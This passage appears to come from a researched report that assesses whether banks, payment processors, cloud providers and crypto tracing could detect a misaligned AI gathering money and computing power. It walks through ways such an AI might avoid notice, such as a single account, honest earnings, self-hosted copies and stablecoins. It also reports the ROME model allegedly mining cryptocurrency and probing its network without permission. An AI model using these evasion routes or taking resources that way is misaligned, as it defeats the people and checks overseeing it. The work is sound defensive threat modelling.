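Banks also lose less from these scams where customers bear the cost. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85 per cent of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of scams. Britain has required banks to reimburse many victims since October 2024, and in the first year victims got back 88 per cent of the losses covered by the rules. This gives British banks a stronger reason to look for scams, including in the accounts that receive the money.

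Once a victim complains, the payment can be traced to the account that received it. British banks share a system that lets the victim's bank alert the receiving bank in real time, so that it can try to freeze the money. If an AI had stolen the money, the complaint would draw attention to one of the accounts the AI depended on and to the person named on it.

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program for recovering stolen money does similar work across borders. Of the $362.6 million reported to it in fiscal 2025, its partners froze $182.2 million and victims got back $95.5 million, or about 26 per cent of the total. That share is far above any published interdiction rate. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone such as a supplier or senior executive to redirect a payment.

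These are mostly large thefts. FinCEN counted 392 referrals in the year, so the average referral involved about $925,000. Under the programme, a prompt complaint can get results when the sum is large enough to justify international effort, but someone who loses $158 from a card can't expect the same response.

### Honest earnings and unwanted spending

Fraud software checks whether a buyer has the right to use the card and is likely to dispute the payment later. If an AI sold translations or computer code to satisfied clients, they would be authorized to use their cards and would not dispute the charges, so even much better software should approve their payments. The same applies when the AI pays for computing power from its own funded account. These systems are not meant to flag honest earning, so approving such payments is not an error by their standards.

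An AI that already had permission to use a company's card would be harder to catch if it bought computing power that nobody had asked for. The card, the device and perhaps the seller would all be familiar, so the payment would probably get a low risk score. The company would be a victim of sorts, but it would complain only if an employee read the statement and questioned the charge. Processors are also starting to score the likelihood that a malicious bot made a payment, but these scores are meant to allow purchases by AI agents that have permission to buy things.

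### Checks on businesses that receive money

To take card payments itself, an AI would need a merchant account. Processors have their own reason to check merchants as well as buyers, since they may have to cover the refunds if customers dispute their payments after a merchant has withdrawn the money and disappeared.

Bakouch describes Stripe's tools for platforms, such as online marketplaces, through which other businesses get paid. Each business gets a fraud score from 0 to 100. One tool examines its website for warning signs, including luxury goods at implausible prices, misspelled brand names in the web address and AI-generated text. Another compares the business's bank details, transactions and disputes with patterns across the network. A third predicts whether the business will leave a debt unpaid for at least 60 days.

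A platform worried about a merchant can ask for proof of identity, stop it from taking payments, delay its payouts or close its account. It can also hold back part of the merchant's takings as a reserve to cover future refunds. If a shop takes $20,000 a month and the platform holds back 10 per cent, the reserve contains $12,000 after six months. If the owner then vanishes and customers dispute $8,000 of purchases, the reserve covers all of it. Paying the shop a week late would let the platform hold roughly another $4,200.

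Unlike the scoring of individual payments, these measures could affect an AI that earned its money honestly. A new shop with no history and a website full of AI-generated text might face a reserve or a delayed payout even if every customer was happy. Either would slow the AI's purchases of computing power, and a human would have to answer any request for proof of identity. But many legitimate businesses now use AI to write their websites, so AI-generated text is weak evidence of fraud and even weaker evidence that an AI is running the shop. If customers keep getting what they paid for, the shop's dispute record will improve and the platform will have less reason to look at it.

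## How cloud and AI providers notice unusual accounts and usage

A misaligned AI with money would probably spend some of it on computing power. It could rent servers from a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Alibaba, and run its own software on them, or it could pay an AI provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, for access to a model. An AI provider receives the text of every request and can search it for signs of misuse. A cloud provider mostly sees how much a customer uses and where the data goes, because customers expect their programs and files to stay private.

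Providers monitor accounts mainly to avoid losing money and to keep criminals off their machines. Their usual controls fit those aims:

| Control | Mainly built to catch | Who usually gets the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and payment checks | Stolen cards, customers who won't pay | The provider's software |
| Limits on new accounts | Large unpaid bills | The provider's staff, if the customer asks for more |
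| Billing alarms | Stolen access, runaway programs | The customer |
| Links between accounts | Fraud networks, banned customers who return | The provider's security staff |
| Traffic and workload patterns | Cryptocurrency mining, attacks on other computers | Security staff at the provider or the customer |
| Human review | Cases that software can't settle | The provider's staff |

### Sign-up checks and limits on new accounts

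Cloud providers often bill at the end of the month, so new customers can use computing power before they pay for it. To make sure it has someone to bill, a provider typically asks for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and checks that the card works. A bank asks for proof of identity however much money a customer has, but a cloud provider may have little reason to if the customer can pay. The card check might stop someone using a stolen card, but it probably wouldn't stop an AI paying from a funded account.

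A valid card doesn't guarantee payment, so providers also limit how much a new account can use. Suppose an AI chip rents for $3 an hour. A customer who ran 100 of them for a 30-day month would owe $216,000 before the first bill arrived. If the provider limited the account to two chips, it could lose at most $4,320 that month.

A customer who wants a higher limit has to ask for it, and staff may ask what the chips are for. Few other controls require an ordinary customer to explain anything. But an AI could truthfully say "running a language model", which is a good answer. Providers also tend to raise limits for customers who pay on time. If an account started at $100 a month and its limit doubled after each paid bill, it could spend $12,800 in the eighth month. The limit would delay an AI by months, leaving more time for something else to expose it, but it wouldn't raise an alarm.

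Customers have talked their way past such limits. In 2024 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a Nebraska man with cheating two cloud providers out of more than $3.5 million in computing power. He had persuaded them to give him more capacity and more time to pay. The providers noticed his strange usage and growing debts, but he deflected their questions. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

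He used the computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that earn new coins. He made nearly $1 million, less than 30 cents for each dollar of computing power. Mining on rented servers usually makes sense only if someone else pays for them, so it is a good sign of theft. An AI that paid its own bills would lose money by mining, so it would have no reason to mine, and a detector built to find miners would not catch it.

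### Billing alarms and stolen keys

Programs identify themselves to an AI provider with an access key, a long password that lets anyone who has it run up charges on the owner's account. A billing alarm warns of spending that is above a set amount or far from the usual pattern. The warning normally goes to the account holder, who knows best whether the spending is legitimate. It would therefore alert a company whose key a misaligned AI had stolen, but if the AI had opened the account itself, the warning would go to the AI.

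A stolen key can sharply change a small customer's usage. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. Someone obtained their key and ran up about $82,000 in two days. Even a crude alarm would detect a bill 455 times the normal size, but an alarm that only sends an email doesn't stop the spending.

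The developers reportedly asked Google for relief, but it had offered none when Maruccia wrote. A provider that can pass on the loss has less reason to block unusual spending, as does a card issuer in the same position. The provider still risks losing the customer, and a three-person firm may be unable to pay.

The theft of a key from METR, the AI testing organization, went unnoticed for much longer. A researcher's home-made application accidentally exposed the key to the internet in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits for publicly available models. METR found no sign that the thief had reached sensitive data.

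METR's ordinary work hid the theft, because its evaluations use huge amounts of model access and staff were so used to strange error messages about usage limits that new ones didn't stand out. The internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit a limit. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to question, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

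The theft averaged about $28,600 a day. For illustration, suppose that METR's normal usage varied from day to day with a standard deviation of $20,000. On a typical day, the theft would have raised usage by only 1.4 standard deviations, too little to stand out. But if each day's usage were independent of the last, the standard deviation for a 21-day total would be

$20,000 × √21 ≈ $91,700,

and $600,000 is about 6.5 times that. An alarm on the three-week total would then have caught what a daily alarm missed. Real usage is less convenient, because a large evaluation can raise spending for days at a time, but the example shows why an organization with erratic usage needs to look at totals over several weeks as well as single days.

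Staff eventually recognized that the increase didn't come from an evaluation and traced it to the exposed application. METR then told the model's developer. METR's account doesn't mention any warning from the developer, which presumably saw a trusted partner doing more of its usual work. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, begun monitoring keys for unusual use and tried to eliminate uninformative alerts.

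As far as anyone knows, the thief was a person or group outside METR, but an AI with a stolen key could have blended in the same way. METR's specialists in dangerous AI took three weeks to notice $600,000 of usage that wasn't theirs, so they would probably have missed a theft of $600. METR eventually found out because it could compare the usage with its staff's work, which a cloud or AI provider usually can't do.

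In May 2026 a second group of attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. METR relied on outsiders, as Bank of America often had. It learned from a tip-off that it was a target, and an independent researcher pointed out a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. The attackers had probed the flawed service but apparently hadn't found the flaw.

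### Links between accounts

Someone trying to hide heavy computing use can spread it across many accounts. Each account may look ordinary, so providers search for signs that the same customer controls several of them.

In the best public example, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Their aim was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers allegedly bought it from resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

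That works out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate business might easily make in a day. A single request could also look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would mean nothing until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The evidence that exposed each campaign was different:

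| Developer | Exchanges | What connected the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Technical details of requests that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical details of requests and infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

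The DeepSeek case shows how payment details can expose a network of accounts, though they were only one clue among several. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to individual researchers. An operator can easily vary the wording of its requests, but every account still needs a way to pay, so an AI paying for many accounts from a few sources of money could be discovered in the same way.

Anthropic didn't always discover the campaigns early. It noticed MiniMax's before MiniMax released the model it was training, but that campaign was by far the largest. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to see. Resellers mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Blocking accounts one at a time therefore did little to stop the traffic, although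 Anthropic eventually identified the operators from it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the episode to argue for stricter chip export controls, so its account of the developers' motives is partisan. Its description of how it found the accounts is more useful here. It can't reveal how many networks the company missed, and a small one would be much easier to miss. A network of *k* accounts contains

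*k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, and a slip that connects any pair can lead investigators to more. Suppose that each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some revealing detail. With 24,000 accounts there are about 288 million pairs, so investigators could expect to find 288 connections. With ten accounts there are 45 pairs and almost certainly no connections. Real slips are not so random, since one shared card can connect hundreds of accounts at once, but exposure still grows much faster than the number of accounts.

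This fits the view, held by both sides of the 2024 debate, that an AI would become easier to detect as its operations grew. An AI with a single paid account would leave no links for these methods to find.

Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. If firms do compare such evidence, an AI banned by one provider would find it harder to start again at another. Anthropic has also strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

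### Traffic patterns and the ROME case

Providers also look for activity that is suspicious no matter who is paying. A server that contacts known mining services or scans other computers for weaknesses is likely to trigger an alert. One team of AI developers traced such an alert to a model they were training.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a model that writes code and operates software. ROME practised tasks in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. A scoring system rated each attempt, and training made successful behaviour more likely.

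Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which inspects traffic to and from a customer's machines, flagged a burst of security violations on the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed this was an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured control or an outside break-in.

But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. Staff compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. According to the paper, the logs showed the model taking the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted some of the team's chips to mining and opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud, though none of its tasks had called for either.

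Taken at face value, this incident fits what the tripwire argument predicts. An AI took computing power without permission, a commercial security product raised an alarm, and people traced the alarm to the AI. The developer already rented the servers involved, so no sign-up check applied.

Some sceptics think ROME may not have chosen to mine. Coding agents often install software packages from public collections, and criminals sometimes hide malicious code in them. If ROME installed such a package while working on a task, the package could have done the mining and opened the outside connection by itself. The connection is the best evidence for this reading, because ROME was already running inside Alibaba's cloud and had no obvious use for a way in from outside. A criminal would have wanted both that access and the coins.

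The team had the logs and its critics did not, which counts in the team's favour. But the evidence described in the paper fits both explanations. Installing a package is itself a step that the model starts by running code, so the alerts would have coincided with ROME's activity either way. In terms of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if ROME chose to mine ÷ chance of the evidence if a package did it).

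If matching times were almost certain under both explanations, the ratio would be close to 1 and the match would barely change the odds. The exact commands would be much more informative, but the paper's account of the incident doesn't quote any. A command to start mining would point to ROME, and a command to install an apparently harmless tool would point to the package.

A third possibility is that ROME treated the sandbox as an obstacle to its assigned task and tried to get round it. That could explain why it probed the network, and perhaps the outside connection, but mining would not have helped it write code. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which sounds like Bostrom's instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that ROME planned to keep or spend any coins. The case is therefore good evidence that a firewall can catch mining on AI training servers,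 though it only weakly supports the idea that an AI went looking for money.

Either way, the firewall caught ROME's servers doing something human criminals do. If the model had used the same chips to run extra copies of itself, the work might have looked like training and produced no unusual outbound traffic.

### Why paid AI work may never reach a reviewer

Human review usually starts with an alert, and an AI doing ordinary work might never cause one. Suppose it rents eight chips at $3 an hour each, which costs $17,280 over 30 days. It runs copies of itself on them and pays the bill by selling translations and code. The card is valid, the spending is steady and there is only one account. Encrypted requests come in and answers go out all day, as they would for any start-up that runs a language model for its customers.

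Reviewing every customer whose chips run a language model around the clock would mean investigating some of the provider's best customers. If 3,000 accounts fitted the description and a misaligned AI controlled one of them, a reviewer would examine 1,500 on average before reaching it, and might then see nothing wrong with it.

An AI gathering resources would be easier to notice if it bought access to a model instead of renting chips, because the model provider's software can scan its requests. Requests about how to open more accounts or avoid its developers might expose it. Anthropic already runs software that searches for patterns typical of distillation, and a provider could build similar software to detect resource gathering. An AI that ran its own copy on rented chips would not send the provider any requests to scan.

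Even when an alert reaches a reviewer, someone else may have the evidence needed to interpret it. The ROME team found the cause of its firewall's alerts by comparing them with the model's training logs. An outside cloud provider would have had only the alerts. It could have suspended the servers or asked the customer for an explanation, and if the customer was an AI, the AI would have written the reply. The Nebraska case suggests that a plausible reply can delay action even when the usage looks odd and the bills are unpaid.

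### Whether providers must know their customers

Unlike banks, cloud providers in the United States have no general legal duty to identify their customers. The Commerce Department came closest to imposing one in January 2024, when it proposed a customer identification rule for firms that rent out computing infrastructure.

Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that the proposal would have required American cloud providers and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to look for the people behind a foreign company, including anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of it or exercised substantial control. According to the National Law Review, the proposal followed President Trump's January 2021 executive order responding to malicious cyber activity and President Biden's October 2023 order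 on AI. It would have let the Commerce Department restrict access to American cloud services.

The Department of Commerce took comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's order but not the earlier one.

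The rule would have helped only in some cases. It covered foreign customers, so an AI using an American's identity might have faced only a check on whether the customer was foreign. But an AI that applied through a foreign company would have had to name a human owner, as it would at a careful bank. The provider would also have had a name to give investigators if something else exposed the account.

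Since then, American policy has concentrated on stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China but don't clearly cover renting them through the cloud. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, did not treat cloud services as exports. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations.

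The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. IAPS warns that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House, but mentioned no Senate vote. If the bill becomes law, it would give officials the power to regulate access, but they would still have to write any rule on identifying customers.

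Meanwhile, officials have made customer checks a condition of some chip exports. Under a licensing rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, the firm that finally receives certain chips exported to China must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in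 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a single network, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting the work between sites.

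The eight chips in the earlier example are about 1 per cent of that threshold. More importantly, whether the rule applies depends on where the customer's company or its parent has its headquarters, so an AI that rented American servers through an American company would be outside the rule, however many chips it used. The rule could still produce useful records if an AI rented from an overseas data centre that had to identify its users.

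*Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper by Arnold for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that governments establish "compute-KYC", meaning identity checks on people who buy computing power, which is closer to what banks do. Arnold is concerned that North Korea and Iran could use AI to forge documents and launder cryptocurrency on a scale that existing checks can't handle. The paper also calls for standards for cloud providers' liability and for "know-your-API" standards, which would extend the idea of compute-KYC to software connections between firms. It asks the FATF to update its recommendations to deal with autonomous AI agents.

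Identity checks on customers would have the same weakness as those at banks, because an AI with a willing human partner could pass them. Making providers liable for harm done with their servers might change their behaviour more. Providers now have little reason to investigate a customer who always pays on time, and liability would give them one. It would also give them a reason to turn away small or unusual customers who had done nothing wrong, as some banks already do.

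## Cryptocurrency and payments made by AI agents

An AI paying for servers from a bank account would need a person's name on the account. It could pay in cryptocurrency without anyone's name, because software can hold cryptocurrency by itself. The AI would avoid the bank's identity check, but its payments would usually go on a public record, and some firms can freeze the money.

### Why software can hold a wallet

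A bank keeps a record of each account and decides who may use it. A cryptocurrency wallet instead relies on a private key, a very large random number that the wallet's software picks. The software uses the key to calculate an address, which works like an account number. Anyone may see the address, but only someone with the key can spend the cryptocurrency it holds.

To make a payment, the software writes an instruction, such as "send 50 coins from address A to address B", and signs it with the key. The computers that maintain the shared ledger, called a blockchain, check that the signature matches address A and that A holds 50 coins. If so, they record the transfer. They don't check who or what made the signature, so a program can make a payment as easily as a person can.

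*Agent-to-Agent Finance* therefore expects agents to try out financial dealings in cryptocurrency markets before conventional ones, where someone would also have to decide who is liable for them. It doesn't regard cryptocurrency markets as safer.

A wallet also comes without a customer file, so nobody has recorded what an address should expect to receive.

### Where the checks return

People usually turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an exchange, a firm that trades one for the other. In most large economies, exchanges have to identify their customers much as banks do. An AI that wanted dollars in a bank would therefore face two identity checks, one at the exchange and one at the bank.

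Many payments use stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Only some holders deal directly with the issuer, and the rest pass tokens from wallet to wallet without becoming its customers. But the issuer controls the token's software, so it can freeze tokens even at an address whose owner it doesn't know.

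An AI that needed computing power could buy it without using an exchange if the seller accepted cryptocurrency. The seller might then be the only firm that dealt with the AI directly. A cloud provider would lose its main reason to check a customer's identity if the customer paid in advance. Card fraud software is trained on disputed payments, and cryptocurrency has no equivalent of those disputes.

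### What tracing can establish

On most blockchains, anyone can see the amount and time of each transfer and the two addresses involved. To trace funds, analysts look for evidence that one owner controls several addresses and group those addresses. They then label the groups they can identify, such as the wallets of a known exchange or addresses that a theft victim has reported. If money reaches an exchange, investigators can ask the exchange for the customer's identity documents.

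A transfer appears on the public blockchain almost immediately, but identifying who made it requires a label, a customer file or other evidence from outside the blockchain. The grouping of addresses behind that identification can also be wrong. Only a firm or an authority with control over the money can stop the transfer.

Suppose an AI writes code for a small business, receives $2,000 in stablecoins and spends them on servers. Analysts could see both payments without knowing who controls the AI's wallet. But the client may have bought the stablecoins through an exchange that holds a copy of the client's passport, and the server company has a record of what the AI ran. Investigators who already suspected the wallet's owner could question the client and the server company. Otherwise, they would have no more reason to examine this wallet than any other that receives and spends money.

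### The Bybit and Binance thefts

Thefts show how well tracing works under favourable conditions, because the victim knows which transfers to follow. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it in the cryptocurrency ether, from the exchange Bybit after staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, publicly confirmed the theft the same day, and the FBI blamed North Korea within a week.

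Investigators could trace more than a billion dollars in stolen money but stop very little of it. Zhou reported in early March that 77 per cent of the money was still traceable and 3 per cent was frozen. By late April, the traceable share had fallen to about 69 per cent and the frozen share had risen only to about 4 per cent. Zhou said the other 28 per cent had "gone dark".

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was over four times as large. It began shortly after 4 pm in New York on 29 October 2026. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), by the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, describes transfers out of Binance's wallets on ten blockchains.

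Staff noticed the unauthorized withdrawals within about 15 minutes. At about 4:20, the security team saw that more than $1 billion had been withdrawn, according to *바이낸스 8.4조원 해킹에 단 20분* (김, 2026), a Korean article based largely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Around 100 people joined an emergency call within minutes but could not stop the withdrawals. Losses passed $6 billion by 4:40.

Other firms froze part of the money. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Taylor Monahan, an outside security researcher, contacted Tether at 4:38, and that Tether and Circle began freezing tokens less than 30 minutes later. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) gives TRM Labs' timings, which put Tether's first freeze 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle's three minutes after that.

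Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, put the frozen amount at about $3 billion. The company's fuller report on 3 November lowered this to $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted, 45 per cent of the $6.34 billion stolen. Two firms did most of the freezing. Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reports that Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million.

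The share frozen depends on two things:

share frozen = share held in freezable tokens × share still there when the issuer acts.

About half of what Binance lost was in stablecoins, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). If 90 per cent of that was still within reach when the issuers acted, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them unless they reach an exchange or broker willing to freeze them, or the police obtain the keys. This largely explains why so little of what Bybit lost was frozen, even though people noticed that theft quickly too.

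Investigators also kept track of most of Binance's money. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic, another tracing firm, had followed it through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions within five days. By 22 November about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). If that sum doesn't overlap with the frozen money, the two add up to about 81 per cent of the $6.43 billion that Elliptic counted.

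| | Bybit, 2025 | Binance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| Noticed | Same day | Within about 15 minutes |
| Frozen or still traceable | 72% after two months | 81% after three and a half weeks |
| Frozen | 4% | 45% |

Freezing money doesn't return it to its owner. *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) put the frozen total at more than $2.7 billion on 12 November. The FBI had seized only part of that, just over $1.2 billion, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. That is still about 19 per cent of the theft, several times the highest published interdiction rate. Ten days later, Binance had not confirmed how much it had got back.

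A misaligned AI might hold a few thousand dollars that it had earned from satisfied clients. The Binance case shows what issuers can do within an hour of a warning, but nobody would be watching this AI's wallets for losses, and it might never give anyone a reason to warn Tether.

### Who, or what, moved the money

TRM Labs almost immediately attributed the Binance theft to North Korean hackers with "high confidence", partly because it resembled the Bybit theft. At about the same time, Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company had not identified the attackers. Attribution by resemblance depends on a record of earlier thefts, which a misaligned AI acting for the first time would not have. Analysts might mistake it for a human group that uses the same methods.

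The Straits Times reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis inferred that the Binance thieves were using automation because they made thousands of transactions in a short period. A simple script and an AI agent can both move money that fast, and they leave the same kind of trace on the blockchain. Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions. Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model had planned or carried out the theft, though the attackers had used the company's internal AI tool.

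They did so on 20 October, nine days before the money moved. During those nine days, tracing firms had nothing to trace, and only Binance's internal security could have noticed the intrusion. If an AI broke into a company to obtain money, the public record would likewise show nothing until the AI moved the money.

### US rules for stablecoin issuers

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first broad federal law on payment stablecoins, in July 2025. The Act treats approved issuers as financial institutions, according to a guide by the accounting and advisory firm BDO (2026), current to August. These issuers will have to run anti-money-laundering programmes, identify customers, comply with sanctions, and be able to freeze or destroy tokens when an authority lawfully orders it.

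FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed the detailed rules in April 2026 and took comments until 9 June. Regulators missed the Act's July deadline for final rules and had issued none by August. The Act still takes effect on 18 January 2027. A separate proposal on identifying customers was open for comment until 21 August. It would give issuers 12 months to comply after it became final, so it could not bind them before late August 2027.

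The proposed duties differ sharply between an issuer's own customers and everyone else who uses its tokens:

| | Buying from or redeeming with the issuer | Transfers between other people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes | No |
| Monitor activity and file SARs, from $5,000 | Yes | No |
| Block sanctioned people | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze tokens when lawfully ordered | Yes | Yes |

An AI that received stablecoins from clients and used them to pay a server company would fall in the right-hand column. The issuer could freeze the AI's money but would have no duty to look for unusual activity. The rules would therefore be much more useful for stopping an AI the authorities had already found than for finding one.

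### Could an AI live on cryptocurrency?

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April 2026, argues that an AI system could soon pay for its own operation without continuing human help. Because it would lack a natural person's identity, it would rely on sellers that accept cryptocurrency for servers and access to AI models. Some such sellers already exist.

The paper describes four levels of independence. At level 1, the agent runs on a human sponsor's accounts. At level 2, it holds its own funds and its expected revenue covers its costs:

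expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

An agent at this level is still tied to a particular server or account. Shutting that down stops the agent, however much money its wallet contains. At level 3, an agent can start copies elsewhere faster than defenders shut them down, and at level 4 it can also revise its own methods and code when conditions change. Tracing payments could help defenders, because copies that pay from one wallet leave a public link between their servers.

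The paper argues that the parts exist but doesn't report an agent that has combined them. For earnings, it cites an AI agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. It separately cites a model that, according to its developer, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. Together, these figures would leave a surplus of about $32, but they come from different systems, and the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent. The money also came through online platforms, which may well have required a person's account.

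The paper finds little evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. It cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard, but agents have improved so much since then that this score is a poor guide to what the best ones could earn now. Other examples in the paper include a chatbot with its own wallet and social media account. Most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically the launch of a novelty coin, so they are vulnerable if a platform changes its policies.

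The paper also concentrates on agents that pursue goals their developers gave them, such as making money. In the two arrangements the paper describes as likely to appear first, the developer shares the agent's wallet or takes a cut of its income. Those payments could lead investigators to a named person who probably has a bank account. A misaligned AI would have no reason to pay its developer, so it would not leave this trail. But it might also have no developer willing to set up its wallet or accounts.

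Stablecoin issuers can freeze the coins in a wallet even though nobody can disable the wallet itself at the level of the blockchain. After the Binance theft, Tether and Circle froze more than $2 billion this way in about an hour. The paper's claim that wallets are essential to an agent's independence because nobody can disable them now looks too strong. An agent that kept its savings in stablecoins could lose them all at once if someone persuaded the issuer to freeze them.

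The paper suggests preventing harm by watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing resources, adding costs to fully automated activity, and using tests that separate people from machines. Shops that want AI agents as customers are moving away from these tests and need a way to admit some machines and refuse others.

### Know your agent

"Know your agent" schemes try to answer questions that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, put this way: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Ant has a commercial interest in building these systems. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026), which quotes Bian, also cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could handle as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030.

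The examples below apply the full set of checks to an agent that books business travel.

| Check | What the record might contain | What could expose a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company that registered the agent | Nobody has registered it |
| Capability | Approval to book travel | It tries to rent servers |
| Authority | A limit of $2,000 a trip until 30 June | It spends more, or spends in July |
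| Provenance | A signed link from each booking to an employee's request | No request explains the payment |
| Recourse | A person who can cancel the agent's access and arrange refunds | Nobody answers for it |

These checks become harder when several systems take part in one purchase. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes a firm that may delegate a task to an agent that relies on another company's model, a separate wallet operator and perhaps further agents. Anyone checking whether a payment was proper has to establish that each significant step stayed within the original instructions, which a valid signature on the last step doesn't prove.

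The card networks have begun by checking an agent's identity and authority. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets a shop distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of the customer's card number. In September 2026, Ant's international arm began working with both networks through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. They are developing a common framework that would let one system recognize an agent approved in another.

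According to an April 2026 International Monetary Fund note cited by Gordon, an AI agent can give different answers to the same prompt, while payment systems rely on predictable rules. Checking an agent when it registers is therefore not enough, and spending limits have to apply to every payment it makes.

### Do honest agents make a dishonest one harder to find?

Honest agents make automated payments normal. If almost all of a shop's customers are people, rapid purchases at four in the morning suggest that software is paying. Once millions of honest agents shop this way, such purchases are only weak evidence of anything suspicious. A missing credential could be a better clue, but only if nearly every honest agent has one.

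Suppose there are 10 million honest agents and 10 misaligned ones, and none of the misaligned ones has a credential.

| Honest agents with credentials | Honest agents without | Chance that an agent without one is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 0.0002% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 1% |

While credentials are optional, an agent's lack of one is almost no evidence that it is misaligned. If there were ten million legitimate agents and ten misaligned ones without credentials, and 99.99 per cent of the legitimate agents had credentials, investigators could examine all 1,010 agents without them and find the ten. Voluntary schemes are unlikely to reach that level, because shops lose sales when they refuse agents without credentials. For the next few years, agent payments will probably make a misaligned AI harder to spot. A rule that required credentials could reverse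 this if shops could also recognize an AI posing as a human customer.

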